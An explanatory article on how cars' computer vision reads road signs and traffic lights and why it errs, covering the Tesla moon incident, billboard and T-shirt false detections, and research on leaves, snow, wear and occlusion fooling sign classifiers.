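# Why computer vision misreads the road: altered signs, covered signs, glare and the moon

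## How does a car read a sign or a traffic light?

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Cars use it to find road signs in camera images and identify what they say, which is called traffic sign recognition, and to find traffic lights and identify their colours. Sign recognition is now common. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found evidence of it at at least thirteen. Some cars only show the speed limit on the dashboard. Others brake for a red light, and a few thousand carry passengers without a human driver.

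These functions make mistakes. A car may fail to stop at a stop sign hidden behind a branch, display 80 where the sign shows 30, or slow down because it mistakes the moon for a traffic light. Researchers have also produced such errors on purpose with stickers, posters and projected light.

Signs and traffic lights are small, and their meaning lies in colour and fine detail. Some cars carry radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), but neither is much use for reading them. Cameras therefore remain the dominant sensor for signs and lights, while lidar and radar mostly help with position and bad visibility, according to *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026).

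### From light to pixels

A lens behind the windscreen focuses light onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. In a typical colour camera, each cell sits under a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring cells. Every later step works from the resulting grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers. If a sign is too distant, blurred or overexposed in a frame, no later step can recover the missing detail from that frame alone.

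A stop sign 75 cm wide and 50 m ahead spans 2 × arctan(0.375/50), or about 0.86 degrees. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 50-degree view has roughly 38 pixels per degree, so the sign is about 33 pixels wide, less than 2 per cent of the picture's width. Real cameras give similar figures. With the camera used for Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset*, a 90 cm motorway sign measures about 50 pixels at 30 m.

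At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 m a second and reaches a sign 50 m away in about 3.6 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 108 frames in that time. The later frames show the sign in more detail because its width in pixels is inversely proportional to distance. A sign 17 pixels wide at 100 m is 33 pixels wide at 50 m and 66 at 25 m. If the car has to stop at the sign, however, it can't use all 108 frames. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes 32 m from this speed, which leaves 18 m, or about 39 frames, to read the sign before braking.

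### From a box to a label

Next, a detector searches the whole image, draws a box around each candidate sign and gives each box a confidence score. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do this in a single pass, which makes them fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then examine them, which Wang and colleagues describe as more accurate. The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections, such as advertisements and tail lights, but also more real signs.

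Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which do their calculations in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function before passing the results on. In a convolutional network, the classic type for images, a small grid of weights slides over the picture and produces a high value wherever the picture matches a certain pattern, such as a slanted edge. Later layers combine edges into corners, digits and outlines.

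Classification then gives the box a label. The network computes a score for every sign type on its list, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the scores for the limits 30, 80 and 50 are 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the software picks 30. The probabilities always add up to one, even when the box contains an advertisement, so 0.87 doesn't mean the label has an 87 per cent chance of being right. Designers often add an "unknown" class for this reason, but it helps only with objects similar to its training examples.

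Training sets the network's weights. Engineers collect images, people label them, and a program feeds them through the network. For each image, the program computes a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.14 if the correct label is 30 and 2.1 if it is 80. The program then calculates how each weight affects the loss and changes all the weights slightly to lower it. After many passes over the data, engineers measure the network's accuracy on images not used in training.

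Much of the research relies on two public collections. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, or GTSRB, contains 51,840 images of more than 1,700 physical signs in 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues cut these images from about ten hours of daytime video recorded in Germany in 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*). They kept 30 images of each sign as the car approached, and put all 30 in either the training data or the test data, since a network could otherwise score well by matching near-identical frames. The American counterpart is UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, with 7,855 labels on 6,610 frames and 47 sign types. Its smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels, and its labels record whether something covers part of the sign. In *Detection of US Traffic Signs* (2015), Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi almost doubled the dataset and warned that a system that works well in Europe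 may not work in the United States, because the signs look so different.

The best entry of 2011, a committee of convolutional networks, labelled 99.46 per cent of the German test images correctly. Human volunteers averaged 98.84 per cent, and the best individual reached 99.22. But the task was narrow, since someone had already found and cropped every sign, and each image belonged to one of 43 known classes. More than 15 per cent of the committee's errors came from a single diamond-shaped priority sign, in frames so overexposed that its yellow centre had mostly vanished. People had no trouble with that sign type, whose shape is unique.

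### From one frame to many

A car's camera records video, and a speed-limit label that flickers between 30 and 80 from frame to frame is no use to a driver. Tracking software therefore links the boxes that belong to the same physical sign and pools their labels. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built such a system on a computer small enough to fit in a car. It runs the detector on every third frame and predicts the position of each box in the frames between. A classifier labels each box, and the system stores the last five labels for that sign. Once one label has appeared often enough and with enough confidence, the system locks it and replaces it only if another label has clearly higher confidence. On video from Indian roads, mostly at night, this raised the share of signs with a correct label from 64.75 to 75.33 per cent.

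Pooling also removes errors that last only a frame or two. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the share of reported signs that were real rose from 0.66 for single frames to 0.70 with one standard tracker and 0.72 with another. But when Mishra and colleagues added their tracking and filtering to a rival system, its accuracy fell from 72.90 to 66.98 per cent, partly because the tracker dropped faint detections that were correct. Many production cars also keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, a design called spatial memorization.

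In the same experiments, three recent systems scored between 90 and 94 per cent on still images, by a measure that counts a system's box as correct if it sufficiently overlaps one drawn by hand. On the full videos from which those stills came, they scored between 60 and 71 per cent. The stills excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur, which a car has to deal with on the road.

### From a label to a limit or a braking command

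Once the software has identified a sign, it must determine whether the sign applies to the car, since some signs are only for lorries, the exit lane or night-time. To do this, it combines the camera's result with a digital map and the car's GPS position, which also fill in where there is no sign. Each input can cause errors, and Tesla's *Speed Assist* manual page lists hidden signs, outdated map entries and missing GPS data among the causes of a wrong speed limit.

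*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how cars sold in the European Union must handle speed limits. It separates the *applicable* limit, the legal one for that vehicle on that road, from the *perceived* limit, the one the system has worked out. The system must determine the limit from a numerical sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled another 28 m. When the car exceeds the perceived limit, the system must either warn the driver or cut engine power to slow the car, and the driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder. If the system has no perceived limit and shows an assumed one instead, it must display a question mark beside it.

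Traffic lights are harder to read than signs because they change. The software has to find the light, recognise its state, including arrows and flashing signals, and determine which of several lights governs the car's lane. Pooling frames is also riskier, since a label that was right two seconds ago may now be wrong. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page in Tesla's Model Y manual, describes one cautious approach. The car uses its forward cameras, GPS and map data to find an intersection, draws a red line on the screen at its planned stopping point, and slows down even for a green light. The driver must press the accelerator to continue, unless the car is following another one through. Lights that the software classifies as irrelevant appear faded on the screen, and the car does not slow for them.

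### Learning to drive from the video itself

In the chain described so far, each component passes a named result to the next. Many newer systems train a single network to do more of these steps together. Engineers gather recordings of human driving that pair camera video with the path and speed the driver chose, and train a large network to predict the path and speed from the video. The loss now measures how far the prediction is from what the driver did, so nobody needs to label stop signs. If drivers in the recordings keep stopping at red octagons, the network can lower its loss by responding to red octagons, or to anything else that reliably accompanies a stop, such as a white line on the road or a queue of cars.

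This lets a network pick up cues that nobody wrote a rule for, but it also makes faults harder to trace. When a modular system runs a stop sign, an engineer can check whether it failed to box the sign, mislabeled it or applied a faulty braking rule. A network that turns video directly into a path may have no intermediate results to check. Many designs, however, keep separate outputs for signs and lights alongside the driving output. Some developers also add vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

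### Who is driving

The consequences of an error depend on whether a person is there to catch it. A driver assistance system steers, brakes or warns while a human driver remains responsible, whereas in driverless operation nobody in the car has that duty. The industry usually classifies automation on a scale from 0 to 5 set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At levels 0 to 2, in the words of PAVE's public leaflet *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) specifies that from level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task while it is active, though at level 3 a person must still take over on request.

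Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a level 2 driver-assistance system, and the person at the wheel is responsible for the car at all times (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. Lambert attributes the change to German objections that the old name misled buyers (*Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). The company has promised an unsupervised version for customers' cars in 2027.

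Driverless cars already operate as taxis. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, averaged 3.90 million miles a week without a driver in the second quarter of 2026, and that Tesla's taxi service reached 558,000 in its best week.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False detection | The system reports an object that is not there | The car slows for a traffic light that is really the moon |
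| Missed detection | The system fails to report an object that is there | The car drives past a stop sign behind leaves |
| Misclassification | The system finds the object but gives it the wrong label | The display shows 80 at a 30 sign |
| Misapplied sign | The system reads the sign correctly but applies its rule wrongly | The car takes the limit for an exit ramp as the limit for the motorway |

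A car can misapply a sign even when its camera software reads the sign correctly, because the error occurs when the car turns the sign's label into a driving rule. Better image recognition will not fix this. The dashboard shows a wrong number whether the sign was misapplied or misclassified, so the driver has to look at the sign itself to tell which error occurred.

Any of these errors can have a deliberate or an environmental cause. In a deliberate attack, someone alters a sign or adds an image to cause the error, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A *hiding attack* produces a missed detection, and an *appearing attack* produces a false one. Environmental causes include leaves, snow, low sun, fog and objects that look like signs or lights. Tesla's manual warns that, with the traffic light function, the car may brake for a light or stop sign it has detected by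 mistake and may ignore an intersection hidden by a tree or a large vehicle. The European Commission's two-second rule applies only when an uncovered, undamaged sign is in plain view for at least one second, with no fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sun. A separate function, degradation detection, should notice when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver.

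## Why did a car take the moon for a traffic light?

In July 2021 a Tesla owner named Jordan Nelson was driving down a highway at dusk with a yellow moon low in the sky ahead. There were no traffic lights on the road, but amber ones kept appearing on his car's screen. He filmed both the screen and the view through the windscreen and posted the clip on Twitter, telling Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the moon was "tricking the autopilot system". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, lists this false detection as incident 145, *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*.

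### What the clip shows

A Tesla's screen shows a simple picture of the road, including the car's planned path and the vehicles around it. In Nelson's clip, an amber traffic light appears in this picture, comes closer and passes, and then another appears. The Indian newspaper Udayavani counted 13 of them in *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021), and the copy of the clip in NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Features Mistakes Moon For Traffic Light* (2021) lasts 23 seconds. The car held a steady 64 miles per hour (28.6 m a second) and drove through every light, as Robitzki noted in *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light*. If the lights came at even intervals, the software added one about every 1.8 seconds, or every 50 m of road.

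The evidence that the car slowed down is weaker. Nelson wrote that it "wanted to keep slowing down", but the speed on the screen does not visibly change. When another user asked him about this, he replied that there was no firm slowdown, only a slight hesitation when a light appeared, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*. A display in whole miles per hour may not show such a slight change, since a car that slows at 0.5 metres per second squared for half a second loses only about half a mile per hour. But the only evidence of slowing is Nelson's word, and the video does not confirm headlines about the moon slowing Teslas down.

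The moon was full that week, and *Friday's full Buck Moon may be an eerie orange* (Live Science, 2021) reported that wildfire smoke could turn it orange in parts of the United States. In *Tesla Autopilot Is Mistaking The Moon For Amber Traffic Lights*, Dunhill (2021) thought smoke was the most likely cause of the colour. Neither article linked the smoke to Nelson's road, and a low moon often looks yellow even without smoke.

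### What nobody outside Tesla knows

Nelson blamed "autopilot", and many news stories blamed Full Self-Driving. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) pointed to Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, then a beta feature that owners had to switch on themselves. Neither Tesla nor Musk had responded when SlashGear covered the story, and Tesla does not appear to have explained the error since. It is still unknown how confident the detector was, how the software estimated the distance to each light and whether it consulted a map.

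One guess, based on the clip, is that the detector labelled the moon as an amber light, and the software estimated its distance and marked a light at a fixed point on the road ahead. Once the car passed that point, the software would have dropped the light. The moon was still in view, so the detector would have labelled it again, and the software would have marked a new light further on. That would produce the succession of lights on Nelson's screen. A truck carrying traffic lights had produced a very similar display on another Tesla's screen a few weeks earlier, which fits this account but does not prove it.

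Another owner replied to Nelson with a video of the same error, according to Business Insider. Later reports of the error are hard to find, although papers on testing traffic light detectors, such as *TigAug* (2025), still cite the 2021 case. Tesla may have fixed the fault, or owners may have stopped posting about it. A low, yellow moon is rarely directly above the road anyway.

The general problem remains, and Tesla's manual still warns of false detections. In December 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the company about a new investigation into Full Self-Driving. The letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), covers how accurately the system detects traffic signals and how it responds to them. The investigation began with allegations of manoeuvres that may have broken traffic law, which is more serious than hesitating on an open highway.

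### A lens 33 metres away

A single camera image records how large an object looks, which depends on both its width and its distance. The formula from the stop sign example gives the angle it spans. NASA's *Moon Fact Sheet* lists the moon's apparent diameter as 1,896 seconds of arc, or 0.53 degrees, at a distance of 378,000 km. It averages about 0.52 degrees and ranges from 0.49 to 0.56, according to the-moon.us' *Lunar Fact Sheet*.

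A traffic signal lens 30 cm across spans 0.52 degrees at 33 m, the same angle as the moon, and a 20 cm lens spans that angle at 22 m. In the camera from the earlier example, which has about 38 pixels per degree, the moon and the 30 cm lens at 33 m would each be 20 pixels wide. If both are round, bright and amber, a detector cannot tell them apart by size in that frame.

As the car drives forward, the moon and a traffic light quickly move apart in the picture. The table is for a traffic light whose lens is 4 m higher than the camera, and a moon that starts at the same place in the picture.

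| Distance driven | Time at 64 mph | Width of the lens | Lens's angle above the horizon | The moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 s | 20 pixels | 6.9° | 20 pixels, 6.9° |
| 8.25 m | 0.29 s | 27 pixels | 9.2° | No change |
| 16.5 m | 0.58 s | 40 pixels | 13.6° | No change |

After 16.5 m the car has halved its distance to the traffic light, so the light's lens looks twice as wide. The lens also appears higher in the picture, as anything overhead does when a car approaches it. The same 16.5 m shortens the car's distance to the moon by about one part in 23 million. At 30 frames a second, the software has 17 frames to detect the difference. Boxes drawn by a detector often shift by a pixel or two between frames, but that would not hide a lens growing from 20 pixels to 40.

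The check takes longer for lights that look far away. Braking from 64 mph at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes 136 m, and at that distance the lens is about 5 pixels wide. Half a second of driving adds roughly half a pixel. A car that waited for clear growth before responding to a distant light would have to brake harder afterwards, so designers have a reason to act on the first few detections. This reason is weaker for the moon, which looks like a lens close by.

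These distances may also explain why Nelson felt a hesitation instead of hard braking. To stop within 33 m from 64 mph, a car would have to slow at 12.4 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. According to Tesla's manual, the car should not drive through a yellow light when it has enough distance to stop safely. If the 2021 software followed a similar rule and placed each false light that close, carrying on was the correct response. Only Tesla's data could confirm this.

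### Checks that would have caught it

Checking whether the light grows as the car approaches is the easiest test, because it needs only the video that the car already records. The software can also use a map of traffic lights, and give less weight to a light detected on a stretch of highway with no junction. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) raises the reverse possibility, that a car could treat a light as red when the map shows one but the car can't detect it.

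Tesla warns, however, that even its latest map data lacks some lights and stop signs, so the function relies heavily on the cameras. Temporary lights at roadworks may not be on any map. A car that ignored every unmapped light would eventually drive through a real red one, so it is safer to use the map to lower the software's confidence in a detection than to overrule the camera.

The software can also look for what holds the light up. A real lens sits in a housing, usually with two others, and the housing hangs from a pole, an arm or a wire. The moon has only sky around it. A housing a metre tall would span about 67 pixels at 33 m, which is plenty for a detector. This check works well by day but less well after dark, when a black housing can be invisible against the sky. Cars with lidar can also use laser pulses to tell the two apart, because a housing 33 m away reflects a pulse and the moon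 returns no usable echo.

The car only has to establish that the object is not a fixed light 33 m ahead, and none of these checks involves astronomy. It does not need to recognise that the moon is hundreds of thousands of miles away, as Business Insider argued any decent system should. What we can conclude from the error about a machine's understanding of the world is a separate and harder question.

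The sun looks nearly the same size as the moon, and owners had reported cars making the same mistake with it a year earlier. In *AP sees the sun as a Red traffic light at dusk*, a thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum, one driver described driving towards a setting sun at 65 mph on a freeway. Smoke had turned it into a small red disc at about the height of a traffic light. He judged it to be the size of a signal 100 feet (30 m) away, close to the calculated distance. The car showed a red light several times and slowed gradually, as it would for a junction.

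A driver in Seattle saw a milder version of this error while waiting at real traffic lights. His car showed the sun as an extra light that switched between yellow and red and vanished once he pulled away. He guessed that the real lights on either side had caused the mistake. The car's movement may have corrected it, but the freeway driver's car kept making its error at a much higher speed.

### Other things that look like signs and lights

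These are the best-known cases of the kind. In all but the last, the car was a Tesla.

| Date | Object | What the car took it for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Burger King sign | Stop sign | One owner's video |
| 2020 | Sun | Red or yellow light | Owners' accounts, one with a photo |
| October 2020 | Letters on flags | Red and yellow lights | One owner's video |
| April 2021 | Stop sign printed on a billboard | Stop sign | Video of the car stopping, photo of the billboard |
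| June 2021 | Traffic lights on a truck | Traffic lights along the road | Videos of the screen and the truck |
| July 2021 | Moon | Yellow light | Two owners' videos |
| August 2021 | Stop sign on a T-shirt | Stop sign | A remark by Musk |
| May 2024 | Stop sign on a T-shirt | Stop sign, or possibly a road worker's sign | Several videos of Waymo cars |

Tesla features heavily in the list partly because its cars show what they detect on a large screen, which owners can film. If a car makes the same error without displaying it, the driver has no footage to post. The list also doesn't include how many signs and lights the same cars read correctly.

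The truck case is the most similar to the moon case. In June 2021, the owner of a Tesla Model 3 filmed a stream of traffic lights that seemed to fly out of the vehicle ahead at about 80 mph. A second video showed that the vehicle was a truck loaded with traffic lights, all switched off, as Futurism reported in *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* The detector identified the objects correctly, but the software then treated the cargo as equipment fixed to the road, so the case resembles a misapplied sign more than a false detection. Checking for a housing would not have helped, because these lights had real ones. Checking whether the lights grew in the picture would have helped, because a truck that keeps its distance stays the same size. Futurism saw no sign that the car tried to brake hard.

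A car that is standing still cannot check whether a light grows larger as it approaches. In October 2020 the owner of a parked or waiting Model 3 filmed its screen, which showed a traffic light switching between red and yellow. Outside, two flags with the word "coop" in red and orange letters were waving at a petrol station. Interesting Engineering's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (2020) attributed the changes to the round letters, whose colours shifted as the cloth moved. The car was in no danger of acting on the mistake, but the flags differed visibly from a traffic light, since they had no housing and fluttered in the video.

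Signs printed or painted on fixed objects are harder to reject because they grow in the picture just as a real sign does. In a YouTube video that appears to date from 10 May 2020, weeks after Tesla released its traffic light and stop sign function, a Tesla mistakes a Burger King sign for a stop sign. As it comes over a hill towards the sign on a 40 mph road, the car repeatedly announces that it is stopping for traffic control and begins to slow, "and then it figures it out", as the driver puts it in Rapier's *Tesla's Autopilot confused a Burger King sign for a stop sign*.

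Burger King used the footage in an advertisement that June and offered free burgers to drivers who posted a photo, which made some people suspicious. The Next Web, a technology news site, openly doubted the story. But the original video had drawn only about a thousand views in the six weeks before the advertisement, so it was hardly a publicity stunt at first. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs* reported that several Tesla owners joined the campaign but none recreated the error. The only evidence of the error comes from one driver on one road. Business Insider reported that Tesla fixed the fault in a later software update.

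The billboard case is better documented. In April 2021 Andy Weedman wrote that his Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign, and that he noticed the billboard only after several drives. The billboard reminded motorists to stop for school buses and included a picture of a stop sign. According to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps "Slamming on the Brakes" When It Sees Stop Sign*, his follow-up video shows the car slowing from 35 mph to a complete halt in the middle of the road. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the braking happened repeatedly. Attackers can also cause this error deliberately. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) made a Tesla stop by inserting a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard.

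Training the network to ignore stop signs on billboards would create another danger, because a real stop sign can stand directly in front of a billboard and look like part of it. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* raises this objection. Size and position are more helpful clues. A stop sign several metres wide, high above the verge and with no post of its own, is almost certainly a picture. But the software needs a good estimate of the distance to judge a sign's size, because a huge sign far away can look as big as a normal one nearby.

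Clothing removes even that clue, because a shirt can show a stop sign of believable size at the edge of the road. Musk joked about this at a Tesla event in August 2021, but didn't demonstrate it. He said he owned such a T-shirt, and "If you flash the car, it will stop", according to *Elon Musk calls Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta technology not great*.

In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, tested Waymo's driverless taxis with a T-shirt that had a stop sign on it. He first wore it while stepping out from behind parked cars, and a taxi stopped. It drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Viewers objected that any car should stop for a man who seems about to step into traffic. Mulach reported in *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* that Carr then repeated the test from the pavement, and the taxis stopped in three of four attempts. Carscoops reported that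 the results were less consistent at night and suggested that the shirt reflects less light than a real sign.

Because none of the four attempts included a plain shirt for comparison, there is some doubt about what stopped the cars. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) described the case as a hazard that had harmed nobody, in which the cars misread the shirt as a real signal. Carr suspected that the taxis took him for a construction worker holding a stop sign, and Waymo did not immediately comment. If he was right, the fault is difficult to remove, because a car must obey a road worker's sign even though that sign, like the shirt, is missing from the map and has no fixed post.

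## What happens when a stop sign is partly covered?

When leaves, snow or a parked lorry cover part of a stop sign, which researchers call occlusion, the usual errors are failing to detect the sign (missed detection) and mistaking it for something else (misclassification). Published results range from 99 per cent of signs read correctly to almost none, mainly because the training images differ and some researchers search for the place where a cover causes the most errors.

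### Why a small leaf can change the answer

A classifier uses the whole picture to score each sign type, but some regions affect the score far more than others. Suppose a network gives a clean stop sign a score of 6, of which the letters contribute 4, the outline 1.5 and the red paint 0.5. Its scores for a 25 mph limit and a yield sign are 3 and 2. Softmax turns these three scores into probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the network classifies the picture as a stop sign.

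A leaf over the letters lowers the stop score to 2, which makes the speed limit sign the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.58. A leaf of the same size on plain red paint lowers the score by at most 0.5, which leaves the stop sign's probability at 0.90. These numbers are invented, and real networks combine evidence less neatly. A real leaf also adds edges and colours that can raise another sign's score.

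Training does little to stop a network from relying on a stop sign's letters if nearly all the training signs are fully visible. Once the network can use the letters to distinguish stop signs from everything else, the loss is low, and learning to recognize the signs without the letters would barely reduce it further.

A driver can recognize a partly covered stop sign from its outline alone, because no other American road sign is an octagon, and "ST P" is still easy to read when the O is covered. The driver can also see the junction, the white line across the lane and the cars waiting at it. A classifier that receives only a cropped picture of the sign can't use these surroundings.

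### Leaves and snow in the worst place

In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five American signs. They targeted LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers that classifies signs into 16 types. Each leaf covered between 10 and 50 per cent of the sign. A program rotated the leaf to eight angles, moved it across a grid of positions, and kept the version that produced the highest confidence in a wrong label.

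The search succeeded for 10 of the 15 pairs of sign and leaf. All three leaves worked on the merge, turn right and pedestrian crossing signs, and none worked on the yield sign. With the maple leaf, the network labelled the stop sign a pedestrian crossing with 59 per cent confidence. The oak and poplar leaves never changed the stop sign's label, wherever the program put them.

Snow had a larger effect. For *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), the same two researchers used image generators to make nine images of snow patches, then searched for the most disruptive place to put each one on five signs from Google Street View. The network misread 43 of the 45 resulting pictures. It misread the stop sign with all nine patches, labelling it "Speed Limit 25" five times. Without snow, it had labelled the same photograph correctly with 85 per cent confidence.

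For the stop sign, each of these searches took more than an hour and a half of computing, whereas a leaf or a lump of snow lands at random. Neither paper reports what share of the positions fooled the network, so we can't work out the chance that one would do so by accident. The papers also assume, without testing it, that people would still read the signs correctly, and they use one photograph of each sign instead of video from an approaching car.

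Classifiers can misread a worn sign far more often when a program has searched for damage that fools them than when the damage occurred by chance. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, trained an image generator on about 4,500 photographs of damaged and undamaged signs to add realistic rust, dirt, cracks and fading to clean signs. For each sign, a program tried up to 450 versions of the damage, making it gradually stronger, until the classifier gave a wrong answer. The eight classifiers tested misread, on average, 91 per cent of the test images in one dataset and 93 per cent in another. By comparison, an ordinary classifier correctly read 90.1 per cent of photographs of signs with real damage.

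Both results can be true of similar networks. If each version of the damage had only a 1 per cent chance of causing an error, and the chances were independent, 450 tries would produce at least one error 99 per cent of the time. The actual search was more efficient because it built on its most promising attempts. Damage chosen to fool one network was less effective on others, fooling them 28 to 64 per cent of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the network used for the search.

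### Signs that nobody covered on purpose

*Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 5,746 pictures of city road signs taken by volunteers. Some signs are in full view, and others are partly hidden by branches, billboards or other objects. The experiments used 12 types of sign, but not stop signs. A recent network called YOLO11x, trained on 11,000 pictures of fully visible signs, labelled 95 per cent of visible signs correctly but only 64 per cent of partly covered ones. It did worst when more than 50 to 60 per cent of the sign was hidden.

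The researchers then tried a simple remedy and drew squares and stripes over the clean training pictures. Networks trained this way scored between 55 and 82 per cent on real covered signs. Training on photographs of real covered signs worked much better. A network the team designed scored 96 per cent, and an older design called VGG16 scored 99 per cent. These last two figures may be somewhat high if photographs of the same physical sign appeared in both the training and the test data. The paper doesn't say whether this could happen, but the makers of the German benchmark took care to avoid it.

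Realistic simulated damage may be more useful than squares and stripes. When Irshad and colleagues added simulated rust and fading to the training pictures, accuracy on signs with real damage rose from 90.1 to 95.4 per cent. Standard image distortions raised it to 93.4 per cent.

### A truck or a branch in the way

A leaf stuck to a sign hides the same part of it in every frame. A parked truck or an overhanging branch is some way in front of the sign, so the part it hides changes as the car moves. Suppose a sign stands 3.5 m to the right of the camera's path, and a tall van is parked with its front 8 m short of the sign and its left side 1.5 m to the right of the path. The van blocks the view until the car is 14 m from the sign. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 32 m to stop with moderate braking, so even a perfect detector would detect the sign too late. A human driver would have nearly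 the same view and would have to rely on seeing the junction or knowing the road. A car can use its map in a similar way.

When part of the sign remains visible, the quality of the detector matters again. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using a driving simulator. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors processed the camera image. The car needed 25.55 m to react and stop on dry asphalt, so the researchers required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within that distance of the sign.

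With a clear view in good weather, the detectors passed the test easily. The researchers then parked an ambulance where it partly covered the sign. At 25.55 m the average confidence was still about zero, and it passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 m away. By the paper's formula, braking alone takes about 12.4 m, which would leave the car less than a tenth of a second to react. In rain and darkness, detection was less steady as well as late. Average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m and then fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m, which could make a car begin to brake and then stop braking.

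The researchers placed the ambulance by hand rather than at random or by search, and graded the cover as low, moderate or high instead of measuring it as a percentage. The detectors were trained on photographs of everyday scenes, not on a carmaker's road data. The pass mark was also strict, because if two of the five detectors detect nothing, the average confidence cannot exceed 0.6. A car with one good detector might therefore react earlier than these figures suggest.

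A passing lorry may hide a stop sign only briefly, but even a brief loss can spoil a stop. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, tested a small indoor car that brakes for stop signs. They waited until the car had a stable detection, then used a printed patch to make the detector lose the sign during the approach. Losing it for half a second spoiled the stop in 50 per cent of trials, and losing it for a full second in 90 per cent. A car with spatial memorization, which remembers where a sign is, should cope much better because it had already found the sign.

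Detecting that something is blocking a sign also helps, because the car can then slow down before the software has identified the sign. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a classifier estimates how much of each sign is covered, in steps of 25 per cent. It recognised 92 per cent of covered signs as covered, but estimated the amount correctly for only 36 per cent of those that were three quarters hidden.

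*Occlusion for Free* (2026) describes another clue that an object is partly hidden, a mismatch between two estimates of its distance. In one street scene, an estimate based on the visible height of a partly hidden pedestrian was 20.8 m. A separate depth estimate gave 13.6 m because it measured the distance to the object in front. For a fully visible pedestrian, the two estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 m. The same comparison might work for stop signs, which come in standard sizes.

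### Do people still do better?

In *Recurrent Computations for Visual Pattern Completion* (2018), Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues found that volunteers could reliably recognise pictured objects with less than 15 per cent visible. Their performance dropped sharply when another pattern immediately replaced the picture, which suggests that the brain needs extra time to fill in what is missing. Recordings from inside the brain also showed that it responded later to partly visible objects than to whole ones. The neural networks of the time, which passed information in one direction only, did poorly on such pictures, but adding feedback connections largely fixed this.

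In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Kortylewski, He and colleagues tried a different solution, replacing the last layers of a network with a model of an object's parts and their usual arrangement. This model can mark a region as covered and leave it out of the calculation. In the worked example above, it would ignore the hidden letters and compare the sign types by outline and colour, which still favour the stop sign. The modified network clearly beat ordinary ones on partly covered objects, even when its training pictures contained none. Gimaletdinova and colleagues cite a similar network that also outperformed ordinary ones on Indian road signs.

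Kortylewski and colleagues also found that ordinary networks remained weak after training on artificially covered pictures. Training on signs covered with squares and stripes gave similarly disappointing results in the 2025 experiments, but training on real covered signs brought an ordinary network to 99 per cent. So a special design may be unnecessary for a short list of sign types if the training data contains enough real examples. This is less clear for hundreds of sign types, because unusual signs behind unusual objects will always be rare in the data.

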